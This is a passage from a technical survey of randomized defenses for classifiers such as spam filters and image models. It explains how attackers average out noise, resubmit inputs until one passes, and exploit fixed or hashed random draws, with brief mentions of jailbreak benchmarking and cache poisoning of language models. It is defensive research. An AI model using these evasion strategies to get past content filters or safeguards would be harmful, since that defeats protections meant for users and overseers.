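| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Noise, retrained | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Retrained, majority of many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right under attack than the classifier without noise, even though it scores better in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness. It scores better there partly because it had already misclassified some of the easier targets before the attack. This gain disappears as the defender recovers the lost accuracy.

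### Attackers who see only the answers

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise can hinder an attacker who knows little about the defense and can send only a few queries. Many attackers of commercial systems have no copy of the model and must work from its answers. In a typical attack of this kind, the attacker makes a small change to the image, checks whether the model's score for the correct label has fallen, and keeps the change if it has. Noise makes the attacker keep some unhelpful changes and reject some helpful ones.

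The simplest defense, Random Noise Defense, adds a little noise to the image at every query. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, instead add it to the hidden features, the values the network computes between the image and the answer. They show that the attacker misjudges a change more often when the noise is large compared with the effect of the change, although the benefit levels off as the noise grows. Noise in the right layers misleads the attacker more for the same loss of accuracy.

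Their results are about the best that defenders have reported for fresh noise. On ImageNet, an attack with 10,000 queries reduced the accuracy of DeiT, one of the image models they tested, from 82% to zero. With noise added to its hidden features, the model classified 69.1% of images correctly under the same attack. The noise lowered its accuracy without an attack by only about one percentage point.

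Nguyen and colleagues then let the attacker send each query ten times and average the scores. The next table shows the accuracy of another model, VGG19, on a collection of small images called CIFAR-10 after three attacks, each with a total of 10,000 queries. Without an attack, both noisy versions were right about 95% of the time, compared with 96% for the model without noise.

| Attack | No noise | Noise on the image | Noise on hidden features |
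|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no repeats | 0.1% | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| Square Attack, ten repeats | – | 3.2% | 23.1% |
| SignHunt, no repeats | 0.3% | 21.8% | 42.4% |
| SignHunt, ten repeats | – | 7.6% | 17.0% |
| NES, no repeats | 16.6% | 58.0% | 77.9% |
| NES, ten repeats | – | 78.8% | 86.0% |

Averaging over ten repeated queries made Square Attack and SignHunt more effective, even though it left the attacker with only a tenth as many steps. It let Square Attack undo nearly all of the protection from noise on the image and more than half of the protection from noise on hidden features. Repeating queries made NES less effective, probably because NES already averages over the noise by estimating each direction from many random points around the image, so it gains little from querying the same point twice.

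In these figures, an attack succeeds only if the model misclassifies the altered image in most draws. An attacker who needs just one misclassification, like the persistent attackers that Lucas and colleagues study, has an easier task.

### When repeats use up the budget

Repeating queries also works poorly when an attacker has a limited number of them and needs answers about many different inputs. Someone copying a whole model, for example, sends it many inputs and trains a new model on the answers. *CREDIT* (2026), which describes a defense against such copying, points out that an attacker who has q queries and repeats each input m times gets answers about only q/m different inputs. In its tests, the copy got worse as the number of repeats went up. The argument doesn't apply well to spam, because a spammer needs accurate answers about the boundary near one message more than answers about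 many different messages.

Even a large query budget may not be enough if the noise is biased, because averaging recovers the original answer only if the noise doesn't shift the average. The defense in *ADAGE* (2025), which protects models that work on networks of linked data, adds noise to the model's output or swaps some of its labels for wrong ones. It still prevented copying when the attacker repeated each query up to 200 times, and bias in the noise may be part of the reason.

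### Removing the randomness again

Some designers have gone back to defenses that always give the same answer to the same input. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) develop a random and a deterministic version of one method and recommend the deterministic one.

The method changes the model's reported scores but not its predicted label. An attacker normally watches the margin, which is the correct label's lead over the runner-up, and tries to reduce it to zero. Fu and colleagues divide the possible margins into intervals. Within each interval, the system reports a value from either an upper or a lower line. On the upper line, the reported value falls as the true margin falls, so the attacker sees real progress. On the lower line, the reported value rises as the true margin falls. An attacker who accepts a value from the lower line is trapped, because every small improvement then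 looks like a setback.

In the random version, the system chooses the upper line with probability p at each query. Fu and colleagues proved that an attacker who accepts only apparent improvements is very unlikely to cross an interval, even with unlimited queries. If each step can cover at most a tenth of the interval and p is one half, the chance of crossing is at most 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%.

That proof doesn't cover an attacker who sends the same input twice. By repeating an input until two different values appear, the attacker learns both lines' values for it. The larger value belongs to the upper line, which always moves in the same direction as the true margin, so the attacker can ignore the smaller one and proceed as usual. Fu and colleagues give the average number of queries needed to see both values as 1 + 1/[p(1 − p)], or five when p is one half. The correct formula is 1/[p(1 − p)]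 − 1, which gives three. The first query returns one value, and each later query has an even chance of returning the other, so the attacker needs two more on average. Under either formula, the attack takes only a few times as many queries, and the guarantee of 0.2% no longer applies.

In the deterministic version, the system chooses the line based on the true margin, using a pattern of narrow alternating strips, so repeating an input always returns the same value. The two versions did about equally well in the published tests, but none of the four attacks tested repeated its queries. For one model, the worst of the four left accuracy at 61.3% with the random version and 60.9% with the deterministic one. The worst result for Random Noise Defense was 46.4%, and an attacker who averaged repeated queries would probably have lowered it further. Neither version of the Dashed Line Defense protects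 against an attacker who uses only the verdict, since neither changes it.

Microsoft's patent on obfuscating spam filters warned about averaging long before *ADS-C* (2026), which describes another defense against copying a model. *ADS-C* calls any defense that randomizes per query "invertible by repetition" and makes its own changes depend only on the input. *ADAGE* suggests a similar extension that always adds the same noise to the same query. The drawback in *ADS-C* is that some versions of the defense give wrong answers to the same inputs every time, so a legitimate user who gets a wrong answer can't correct it by asking again.

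## Repeating until one attempt succeeds

An attacker who needs only one success can resend the same input until it passes, instead of averaging over many responses. This requires only time and a way to see whether each attempt passed, but it works only if the filter draws new randomness for each attempt.

### How quickly the chance of success grows

If the draws are independent, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives the formula from the spam example for the chance of at least one success:

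1 − (1 − p)^k.

The attacker has an even chance once (1 − p)^k has fallen to one half, which happens at k = ln 2 / [−ln(1 − p)]. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, and for small p the denominator is very close to p, so an even chance takes about

0.69 / p

attempts. The average number of attempts is somewhat higher, at 1/p, because a few unlucky attackers need very many.

| p | Success within 10 attempts | Within 100 | Within 1,000 | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
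|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 693 | 2,995 |

A defender who cuts p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, by a factor of ten makes the attacker send ten times as many copies. That isn't much protection against a script. At one attempt per second, an attacker facing a filter that lets through one copy in a thousand has a 50% chance of success within twelve minutes.

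The same formula covers an attacker who sends different inputs, as long as each has the same independent chance of success. *LaCache* (2026) applies it to a system that stores a language model's answers and reuses them for similar questions. The attacker plants entries, hoping the system will serve one to someone else. In simulations of one such attack, a single entry passed the system's checks about 0.5% of the time, at least one of ten passed 4.25% of the time, and at least one of fifty passed 19% of the time. By the paper's estimate, an attacker would need about 164 entries for a 50% chance that at least one passes. The simulated rates closely match the formula, which was almost guaranteed because the simulation drew each entry independently from the same pool.

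Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, write that any randomized defense fails given enough queries. This is true only for inputs that have some chance of passing, and the number of queries needed can be very large. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, an attacker needs about 690 million attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Repetition also causes errors on harmless inputs. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes a noisy image classifier that can reject an image instead of labeling it. The paper notes that even an unaltered image will probably be rejected at some point if someone submits it often enough. It therefore uses the same noise for every attack in a series on one image. If the noise changed each time, a tester would blame the attacks for failures caused by repetition alone.

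### The nag factor

Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the nag factor, a term borrowed from research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. The attacker, who may be a group, resubmits one input and sees only the returned label. They compare a classifier that uses fresh randomness with a fixed version that makes one random draw and keeps it.

Suppose an input gets past the fresh version with probability p. That version stops it k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The fixed version either always stops the input or never does, and before the draw, the chance that it always will is 1 − p. Since 1 − p lies between 0 and 1, raising it to a power can't make it larger:

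(1 − p)^k ≤ 1 − p.

With two or more attempts, the fixed version is strictly safer unless p is 0 or 1. Fixing the draw doesn't change average accuracy on a single attempt.

Lucas and colleagues state the inequality for each individual input, but it holds only on average, over the possible draws of the fixed filter or over a large collection of inputs. Take ten spam messages that each have a 10% chance of passing. A typical fixed filter blocks nine of them and passes the tenth every time. After ten attempts with each message, it still blocks those nine, while a filter with fresh noise has kept out only 3.5 of the ten on average, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35. For the one message that the fixed filter passes, however, fresh noise is safer, because it has a 35% chance of blocking all ten attempts. A defender who cares about one particular input may get an unlucky draw that always lets it through.

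The size of the loss depends on how errors are distributed across inputs. Repeating a message gains the attacker nothing if some messages always pass and the rest never do. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* similarly warns that the share of targets broken within 100 attempts is not itself an estimate of p.

Real classifiers lie somewhere between these extremes. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues tested a defense called DiffPure, which adds random noise to an image and then cleans it with an image-generating model, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes too. They classified each of 512 CIFAR-10 images ten times. The last column below is calculated from the first and shows what the result would be if every image had the same chance of an error.

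| Images | Average accuracy on one attempt | Right all ten times | Right all ten times, if every image had equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 76.6% | 39% |
| Altered by the strongest attack | 42.5% | 22.7% | 0.02% |

Allowing ten attempts lowers DiffPure's accuracy by 14 percentage points on unaltered images and 20 on attacked ones. These drops are large, but much smaller than they would be if every image were equally likely to be misclassified, because the errors cluster on certain images.

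A tester who classifies each image only once would miss this effect and report about 91% accuracy for the unaltered images. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of accuracy over M attempts requires at least M tests of each image, and that with fewer tests the usual estimate tends to be too high. They advise defenders to test each image at least as many times as an attacker could try it.

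They also put DiffPure in front of a classifier already trained on attacked images. Without DiffPure, the classifier got 60.0% of attacked images right. With DiffPure, under the strongest attacks, it got 51.8% right on an average attempt and 35.2% right on all ten attempts. In this case, adding the random layer lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on an average attempt and by 24.8 points over ten.

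### The experiment with 100,000 noisy copies

Lucas and colleagues tested their argument on randomized smoothing, in which a classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. They took ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, made 100,000 noisy copies of each, and had the underlying classifier label every copy.

They then shuffled the labels for each image and split them into groups of n, where n is the number of copies in one vote. With n = 100, this gives 1,000 separate predictions per image. The share of wrong predictions is that image's p, and (1 − p)^k is its chance of being classified correctly in all k attempts. They averaged these chances over all the images and repeated the calculation for different values of n. The fixed version used the same set of noise patterns for every prediction, so they needed only one prediction per image for each n.

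The random version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, while the fixed version's stayed level. The random version was less accurate at every group size tested, including the 100 noisy copies used in the original work on smoothing. Using more copies makes errors rarer, but the vote on some images is still close. If 60% of an image's noisy copies get the right label and 40% get one particular wrong label, a vote of 100 copies goes wrong about 2% of the time. The attacker then has a 50% chance of getting an error within about 35 attempts.

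The result is more striking because the attacker in this experiment never changes a pixel, so all the errors are ones that smoothing makes on ordinary pictures. But 1,000 predictions per image are too few to reliably detect very rare errors. An image with a true error rate of 0.05% would show no errors about 60% of the time, so the calculated curve provides little information about attackers who make many thousands of attempts.

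The experiment also leaves out a safety measure from the original method. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a procedure that returns no label when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, with 100 copies per vote, it returned no label for 12% of the images. This safeguard limits the chance that a prediction gives a label other than the one an unlimited number of copies would favor to at most 0.1%. Lucas and colleagues always used the most common label, so the full procedure would probably take more attempts to defeat. But the 0.1% limit applies to each prediction separately, so at exactly that rate an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one wrong label in 693 attempts.

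### Other ways to use the same queries

The nag-factor argument applies to an attacker who can retry with little penalty. Kassis and colleagues say that senders of spam and phishing messages can retry as often as they like, while a login page may block someone after about ten tries. At p = 1%, ten attempts give only about a 10% chance of at least one success. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, describes someone who wears patterned glasses to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance. A guard may arrest this person after the first failure, so a low p would deter the attack.

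The argument also holds only if the defender will judge the same input more than once. Purely as an illustration, Goodfellow suggests a simple classifier that stores every input and does not classify any it has already received, so exact repetition never works. The attacker can add small variations, and the defender can then refuse near matches too. Refusing repeats is a problem for e-mail, where two people may legitimately receive the same message and each have it checked.

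Many attackers don't need one particular input to succeed. Goodfellow gives the example of a person who wants to spread a fake image that damages a political cause. Many different images would do, and the person can upload candidates from anonymous accounts to see which ones a detector flags. Suppose the detector misses 1% of fakes and its errors on different images are independent. Then an attacker who tries 69 different fakes has an even chance of getting at least one through, whether the detector uses fresh randomness, a fixed draw or no randomness. Fixing the draw only removes the advantage of resending the same image, so it doesn't hinder an attacker who can switch images.

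An attacker may also do better by using queries to search for the decision boundary. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness makes this search harder, as it did in the tests of noise on hidden features. Removing the noise to prevent resampling would make the search easy again.

The two versions start with equal accuracy only if the attacker chose the input without knowing the draw. An attacker who has discovered a fixed draw can tailor the input to it, as the spammer in the two-boundary example could after a single probe. Lucas and colleagues note that smoothing loses its mathematical guarantee if an attacker knows the noise patterns. But they found that attackers with full access did about equally well against random and fixed smoothing once each vote used at least five copies, though fixing the noise did weaken DiffPure.

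Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier can outperform it in a game against an attacker. Heredia and colleagues later reached the opposite conclusion for classifiers with two possible outputs. In Pinot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a randomized classifier was right on 55% of images under an attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a classifier defended by adversarial training, a standard method that trains the classifier on attacked images. Repeated attempts can only lower the 55%. If every image had the same 55% chance of being classified correctly on each attempt, accuracy over two attempts would be 0.55², or about 30%, which is below the deterministic classifier's 42%. If errors cluster on certain images, as they did for DiffPure,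 the randomized classifier would stay ahead for more attempts.

### One answer or a million deliveries

An attacker who needs only one success can stop after the first, while a mass mailer has to start over with each recipient. The table compares the two when the filter passes each copy with probability 1% and the mailer has a list of one million addresses.

| Copies per target | Chance of getting one answer | Messages the mailer sends | People reached on the list | People reached by sending to new addresses instead |
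|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 million | 96,000 | 100,000 |
| 69 | 50% | 69 million | 500,000 | 690,000 |
| 299 | 95% | 299 million | 950,000 | 2,990,000 |

Someone who wants a single answer can raise the chance of getting it from 1% to about 50% by making 69 attempts. The mailer needs 69 million messages to reach half of the list, and still only 1% of the messages arrive. With enough other addresses, the mailer would reach more people by writing to each of them once. An edit that raised the pass rate to 50% would reach the same 500,000 people with one million messages, so a mailer has much more reason to measure the filter and improve the message than to repeat it.

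The attacker's goal also matters in image classification. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure and classified each altered image ten times. The defense held for 17.2% of the images when a single error in ten counted as a successful attack, and for 39.5% when the attacker had to cause errors in the majority of the ten. The gap is smaller than in the mail example because this attacker could adjust the pixels as well as try again.

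A fixed filter can be a weaker defense than a randomized one against a mass mailer. Goodfellow considers a fixed classifier that is wrong on 2% of inputs. The attacker submits different inputs until one succeeds, which takes 50 attempts on average, and then repeats that input. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 9,950 succeed. If the classifier uses fresh randomness for each attempt, an input that succeeded once may fail the next time. If every input had a 2% chance of success at each attempt, only about 200 of the 10,000 would succeed, however the attacker chose them.

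In practice, some inputs fool the classifier more often than others, so Goodfellow's attacker records how often each one succeeds and concentrates on the best. If the classifier is wrong about even one input more than half the time, the attacker can find that input and then succeed at the same rate by submitting it repeatedly.

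## Tying the random draw to the message, the recipient or the clock

If a filter keeps reusing one random draw, an attacker learns nothing new by sending the same message again. The designer must then choose how long a draw lasts and which messages share it. Joshua Goodman, Robert Rounthwaite and John Platt described most of the options in Microsoft's patent on obfuscating spam filters, US 7,519,668. They filed it on June 20, 2003, three years before Barreno and colleagues suggested randomization, and the patent office granted it on April 14, 2009.

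An ordinary filter treats a message the same way for every user, so a spammer can use trial and error to find one message that passes, then send it to millions of people. To prevent this, the inventors proposed that the filter add a random number to each score, or multiply the score by a factor such as 0.9 or 1.1. With a threshold of 5, factors between 0.9 and 1.1 can change the filter's decision only for messages that score between about 4.5 and 5.6. The inventors wanted a narrow band because users would be upset if obvious spam arrived or obviously good mail disappeared.

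They also warned that drawing a purely random number for each message would not be enough, because the spammer could eventually average out the randomness and find a message that always passes. They proposed calculating the number from the message, its recipient, the sender's address or the time. The table shows which actions give the spammer a new draw in each case.

| The draw depends on | Resending the message | Adding a neutral word | Changing an important word | Writing to another mailbox | Waiting for the next period |
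|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (new each time) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole message | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Its important features | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The recipient | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The time | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A spammer can benefit whether or not an action renews the random draw. A new draw gives the spammer another chance to get through, while keeping the same draw lets the spammer compare two messages as if the filter had no noise.

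### Hashing the content

A hash is a fixed calculation that turns a text into a number, and a small change to the text produces a very different number. If the filter uses the hash as its random number, a message gets the same verdict every time, so the spammer cannot average out the randomness by resending it. Edits can also mislead the spammer. In an example from Microsoft's inventors, a spammer adds "FREE!!!" to a blocked message, which makes it more spam-like. The new hash happens to be favorable, the message passes, and the spammer wrongly concludes that the word helped.

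The idea already appears in an earlier patent, *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*, which despite its title describes a detector for watermarks in images and other media. The detector measures how strongly an image matches a hidden pattern, and answers at random when the match falls between two thresholds. If it made a new draw for each query, an image submitted 100 times might produce 90 detections and 10 misses, showing the attacker how close the image is to a threshold. Calculating the draw from the image makes all 100 answers the same.

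One calculation suggested in that patent adds up all the pixel values and keeps the remainder after dividing by some number. This is a poor hash because an attacker can brighten one pixel and darken another by the same amount, which leaves both the sum and the draw unchanged. The attacker can then compare the two images without noise.

A better hash changes with every edit, but this gives a spammer a new random draw for each edited version. The message that scores 5.2 passes 40% of the time, so a spammer who adds "the" in one version and "on" in another needs to try 2.5 versions on average to find one that passes. The inventors expected spammers to do this, and to average the results over many such versions.

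A draw that depends only on the content is worse than fresh noise against a mass mailer. Fresh noise lets 40% of the copies through, but with a content hash, a version that passes once passes in every mailbox, so the spammer needs only two or three tests to find one that reaches everyone. Even for a message that scores 5.8, the spammer has to try only ten versions on average. A filter without noise would have blocked both messages everywhere.

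### Hashing only the words that matter

To keep spammers from getting a new draw by adding neutral words, Microsoft's inventors proposed hashing only the features that contribute more than a threshold amount to the score, such as 0.01. Adding "the" then does not change the draw. The spammer has to change a word that contributes more than the threshold, without knowing which words do. The first claim of the granted patent covers this version.

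As the claims are worded, only features that raise the spam score enter the hash. Innocent words lower the score, so a spammer could keep adding them without changing the random draw. Suppose the 5.2 message drew +0.3, for a total of 5.5. Adding six innocent words that each lower the score by 0.1 brings the total to 4.9, and the message passes in every mailbox. The hash therefore doesn't prevent the attack that Lowd and Meek carried out against filters without noise.

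The designer could also include strongly innocent words in the hash. Adding or removing any of them would then trigger a new draw, so a spammer could produce 1,024 versions of a message by including or omitting ten such words. The inventors also suggest changing the choice of features over time, which would at least force the spammer to start again.

*MemGuard* (2019) takes a similar approach to protecting the privacy of training data. The attacker tries to tell from a classifier's confidence scores whether a particular record was used to train it. The defense randomly chooses whether to add a calculated change to the scores or leave them as they are. To prevent attackers from averaging out the randomness, MemGuard rounds the values in the input, hashes the result and uses the hash to make the choice, so many slight edits to the input do not change the choice.

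Rounding doesn't absorb every slight edit, though. Suppose the defense rounds pixel values to steps of 16 brightness levels. If the attacker brightens a small color image with 3,072 values by one level, about 190 of those values cross into the next step, so the hash changes even though the image looks the same.

The Microsoft patent also mentions hashing the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. This could work against a spammer who sends everything from one machine, but a spammer who controls thousands of machines can send a test message from each and then use only those with a favorable draw.

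### One draw for each recipient

If each mailbox has its own random draw, a spammer who sends the 5.2 message to a million addresses still gets 400,000 deliveries. But the spammer can no longer tune the message on one account and expect it to reach the rest.

Microsoft's inventors also describe a decoy for a filter that can recognize a spammer's test account by its address, display name or domain. The filter gives that account a number that lets almost everything through, so the spammer models later mailings on messages that reach only that account. The decoy fails if the spammer checks other accounts.

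A spammer with many accounts can measure the filter by sending one copy to each. Fixed draws make some measurements easier. Suppose the spammer wants to know whether deleting a word worth 0.3 points helps, and sends both versions of the 5.2 message to 20 accounts. In any account whose draw lies between −0.2 and +0.1, the original fails and the edited version passes. This happens in 15% of accounts, so the spammer has a 96% chance of seeing it at least once. No account can show the opposite change, because each account applies the same draw to both versions. The spammer has the answer after 40 messages, compared with about 180 under fresh noise. Most of the effort now goes into opening 20 accounts that the provider doesn't connect with each other.

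Tying the random draw to the recipient offers more protection when the attacker wants to reach one particular person. The attacker can still use test accounts to learn which words matter, but not how strict that person's filter is. The attacker usually can't see whether the filter let a message through to the target unless that person responds.

The choice of draw also affects legitimate senders. With fresh noise, a newsletter that scores 4.5 loses a quarter of its copies, spread over all its readers, whereas with recipient draws, a quarter of its readers never get it and the rest always do. Readers who never get it are probably more likely to notice and add the sender to their approved list, but they miss every issue until they do.

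### A draw that expires

The patent's remaining option is to change the number at regular intervals, such as every 15 minutes or every 4 hours. If a spammer tests a few copies, sees them arrive and then sends millions, the filter will be using a different number by the time most of them are sent. This could plausibly happen at the rate of the campaign Kanich and colleagues measured, about 140,000 messages every 15 minutes.

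The spammer can respond by testing again at the start of each period and sending only when the test passes. If every mailbox shares the same draw, the 5.2 message passes in 40% of periods, so the mailing takes two and a half times as long, but nearly all the copies sent arrive.

Tying the draw to the clock limits how often a retry is worth making for an attacker who needs only one success. If each draw gives a 1% chance, the attacker needs 69 draws for an even chance of success. That takes about a minute if every attempt gets a new draw and the attacker makes one attempt per second, about 17 hours if the draw changes every 15 minutes, and eleven and a half days if it changes every 4 hours. The delay may deter an attacker in a hurry, although waiting takes no effort.

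A new draw makes only part of what the spammer has learned obsolete. During a period, every message gets the same random number, so the spammer can compare edits without noise and find out which words matter most. Those word weights remain valid in the next period because only the threshold has moved.

Microsoft's inventors also described a way to change the weights. The provider trains several filters on different messages or different kinds of features, such as common and uncommon words, and chooses among them by time, recipient or message hash. A spammer who has worked out one filter has to start again when the provider switches to another. The benefit depends on how often the filters disagree, and Vorobeychik and Li found that two spam classifiers disagreed less as the defender trained them on more mail.

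### A fixed target is easier to hit

An attacker with a full copy of an image classifier can do more than one who has to learn about a filter by sending messages. Lucas and colleagues measured how fixing the noise affects the attacker with a full copy. They used projected gradient descent to attack DiffPure, the defense that adds noise to an image and then cleans it.

| Noise patterns used | Attacked images classified correctly |
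|---|---|
| One, always the same | 67% |
| Two, in alternation | 83% |
| New noise each time | 88% |

When the noise pattern is fixed, every step of the attack improves the image against the same noise that will be used to judge it. A change that works against one pattern may fail against the next if the noise is fresh each time. Cycling through just three patterns gave the same result as fresh noise.

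Lucas and colleagues emphasize that the fixed version kept 76% of the original robustness. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the cleaning step, which involves no chance in their version. They also tested a defense that adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image slightly to make it more typical under the model. Fixing that noise made almost no difference.

The 88% figure is probably too favorable to fresh noise, since DiffPure was right on only 42.5% of images in an average attempt under the stronger attacks that Wang and colleagues later used. Some of the drop from 88% to 67% may have occurred because fixing the noise let the attack work properly. Repeated attempts would reduce fresh noise's advantage further. If every attacked image had the same 88% chance of a correct answer in each attempt, only 60% would be classified correctly in all four of four attempts, below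 the 67% for fixed noise.

With a cycle of three patterns, an image that the attacker resends can meet only three different draws. If each pattern produced errors on 12% of the attacked images, at least 64% of the images would cause no errors, however many times the attacker resent them. But an attacker who noticed the cycle could tune the image to one pattern and send it three times, which should work at least as well as the attack on a single pattern.

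Lucas and colleagues also recommend a fixed defense because it is easier to test. A tester can choose a few directions in which to alter an image, try every point on a grid, and check whether a gradient attack finds the same errors. They ran this test on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense without randomness that two of them had helped to break in 2020. The grid found 95% of the images known to be vulnerable, while one run of the gradient attack found 63%. On an undefended model the figures were 98% and 92%. The larger gap on the defended model showed that the defense was hiding errors from the gradient attack without removing them. If a defense drew fresh noise for each query, the tester would need to try every grid point many times to tell a real weakness from an unlucky draw.

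### An attacker with unlimited computing power

*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what a system can do without fresh randomness. The system holds a sample of n records from a larger population. An analyst asks for population averages, choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers, and the system must answer to within 0.1 of the true value. If the answers reveal too much about the sample, the analyst can ask a question for which the sample average is far from the population average. Systems that add random noise can answer roughly n² questions before this happens.

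A deterministic system fails after about n log n questions if the analyst has unlimited computing power. The analyst knows the system's rules and can work out what it would answer for every possible sample. At each step, the analyst picks a question for which any accurate answer rules out at least a tenth of the samples still possible.

There is always a question whose answer depends on which sample the system is using. The proof is simplest for what Cohen and colleagues call a natural system, which uses only how a question applies to the records in its own sample. The analyst considers a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with one whose answer is "no" for almost every record and changing one record at a time to "yes". Accurate answers must rise from near 0 to near 1 along the series. Changing one record can affect the answer only for samples that contain it, so the possible samples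 can't all switch from low answers to high ones at the same step. For some question in the middle, different samples therefore give different answers, and the analyst asks that question.

The first version of the paper, from July 2026, extended the result to other deterministic systems only under special conditions. A later revision extends it to all deterministic systems, with a proof the team obtained using ChatGPT. For a sample of 1,000 records, the bound is about 94,000 questions, compared with on the order of a million for a system with fresh noise.

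Secret random bits help only a little against this analyst, who treats the key as one more unknown and eliminates wrong keys along with wrong samples. By the paper's formula, each bit adds about 6.6 questions to the bound, so a 256-bit key adds fewer than 1,700.

But an analyst with realistic computing power can't check every possible key. Cohen and colleagues show that against such an analyst, a deterministic system can answer about as many questions as a randomized one, assuming secure pseudorandom generators exist. These are programs that stretch a short secret number into a long series that looks random to anyone without the secret. The system takes its secret from the sample. The result concerns accurate averages, so its query counts don't apply to spam filters, but it suggests that a fixed draw can replace a fresh one if the attacker can't work out the secret behind it.

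### Errors that stay in place

*ADS-C* uses fixed draws against a different attacker, one who trains a copy of a classifier on its outputs. The basic version is deterministic and changes the reported probabilities but never the top label. An optional version applies a stronger change to a random share of inputs, which can make the top label wrong. A fixed seed determines which inputs get the stronger change, so repeating a query returns the same label, even if it is wrong.

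On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, applying the stronger change to a tenth of the inputs lowered the classifier's own accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. A copy trained on its labels reached 38.5% accuracy, versus 47.0% without the defense. According to the paper, the copy learned the errors because they were consistent. The attacker in these tests sent each image once, unaltered. If a slightly shifted image counts as a new input, an attacker could send several shifted versions and keep the most common label, which would remove many of the errors.

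Another option alters every input by at least a small amount and gives wrong labels to some of the inputs the classifier was least certain about. This lowers the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.3 percentage points. *ADS-C* argues that users would probably prefer permanent errors to answers that keep changing, and that an attacker can't identify the wrong answers without the original model.

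That last argument doesn't apply to a spam filter, where the attacker knows that the message is spam and can see that it arrived, so a mass mailer is looking for a permanent error.

### Keeping the draw secret

Database designers have the most experience with fixed draws, because their users often ask the same question twice. LinkedIn shows advertisers how many people of various kinds responded to an advertisement, and adds noise to the counts to protect individuals. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes LinkedIn's system, which calculates the noise from a hash of the query and a secret number. If the hash left out the secret number, anyone who knew the method could calculate the noise and subtract it.

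The secret also has to be long. Image generators start from random noise calculated from a number called a seed, and *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) shows that common systems allow only 32-bit seeds. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The paper recommends 256 bits.

A later LinkedIn system, described in *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020), adds the date to the calculation, so the noise changes when the data do. Every analyst gets the same noise for the same query, so analysts can't average it out by comparing answers. A spam filter that ties its draw to the recipient has to give different recipients separate draws, because a shared draw would let a spammer use one test account to predict the result in every other inbox. But a spammer with many accounts can average over the separate draws.

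Some systems combine fixed and fresh draws. In *MESS* (2026), a user searches a database without revealing the exact query to the server. The user's software randomly alters the query once and stores the result, then makes a fresh random change to that stored version each time it sends the query. The server can't easily recognize a repeated query, and averaging the repeats recovers only the stored version.

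### Inputs that are hard to vary

Even with a secret key, an attacker can get around a fixed draw by asking the same thing in different ways. Suppose a database adds noise to employee counts, using the key and the exact wording of the query to calculate the noise. An attacker who wants the size of one department can ask how many of its members are 30 and how many are not, then add the two answers. Repeating this with 31, 32 and so on gives new noisy totals, which the attacker can average to reduce the noise.

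*Diffix-Birch* (2018) counters this attack by adding a separate layer of noise for each condition in a query, calculated from the condition and a secret. The condition that selects the department therefore adds the same noise to every answer. Each total contains that noise twice, however the attacker divides the department, so averaging can't remove it.

The designers have to anticipate every way of rephrasing a query. *Diffix Elm* (2022), a later version of the system, has a special rule for rounding. Rounding a column of whole numbers to the nearest whole number changes the query but not the people it selects, so without the rule an attacker could get a second draw for the same count. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019), however, concludes that giving the same noise to the same queries hinders averaging only slightly, and recommends noise that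 grows with the number of queries. That advice would be hard to apply to a spam filter, which would block more and more legitimate mail as the noise grew.

*bioETH-Beacon* (2026), a system for querying genetic data, adds a random whole number, from zero up to a limit, to each count. An attacker can repeat the query and keep the lowest answer. If the added number has eight possible values, six repeats give a better than even chance of seeing the exact count. The paper recommends storing the answer to each query or limiting how many queries each user can send.

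A fixed draw is easiest to defend when users choose from a short list. LinkedIn's advertisers pick a statistic, a demographic group and a time range, which limits the ways to ask about the same people. E-mail and requests to language models are free text, which an attacker can reword almost endlessly without changing the meaning, and no hash reliably maps all the versions to the same value. Even identical wording may not get an identical answer from a language model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reran prompts on models set to always choose the most likely next word, and 6.3% of the responses changed. The models broke near ties between words differently, depending on which other prompts the computer was processing at the same time.

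## Deciding by a vote over many random copies

Randomized smoothing, the voting method that Lucas and colleagues tested with repeated attempts, uses randomness internally. It still gives almost the same answer each time a query is repeated, except for inputs close to the decision boundary.

### What a majority does to the odds

Suppose a harmful input gets past a classifier on 30% of its noisy copies. If the system classifies five copies and follows the majority, the input passes when at least three copies pass. The chance of that is

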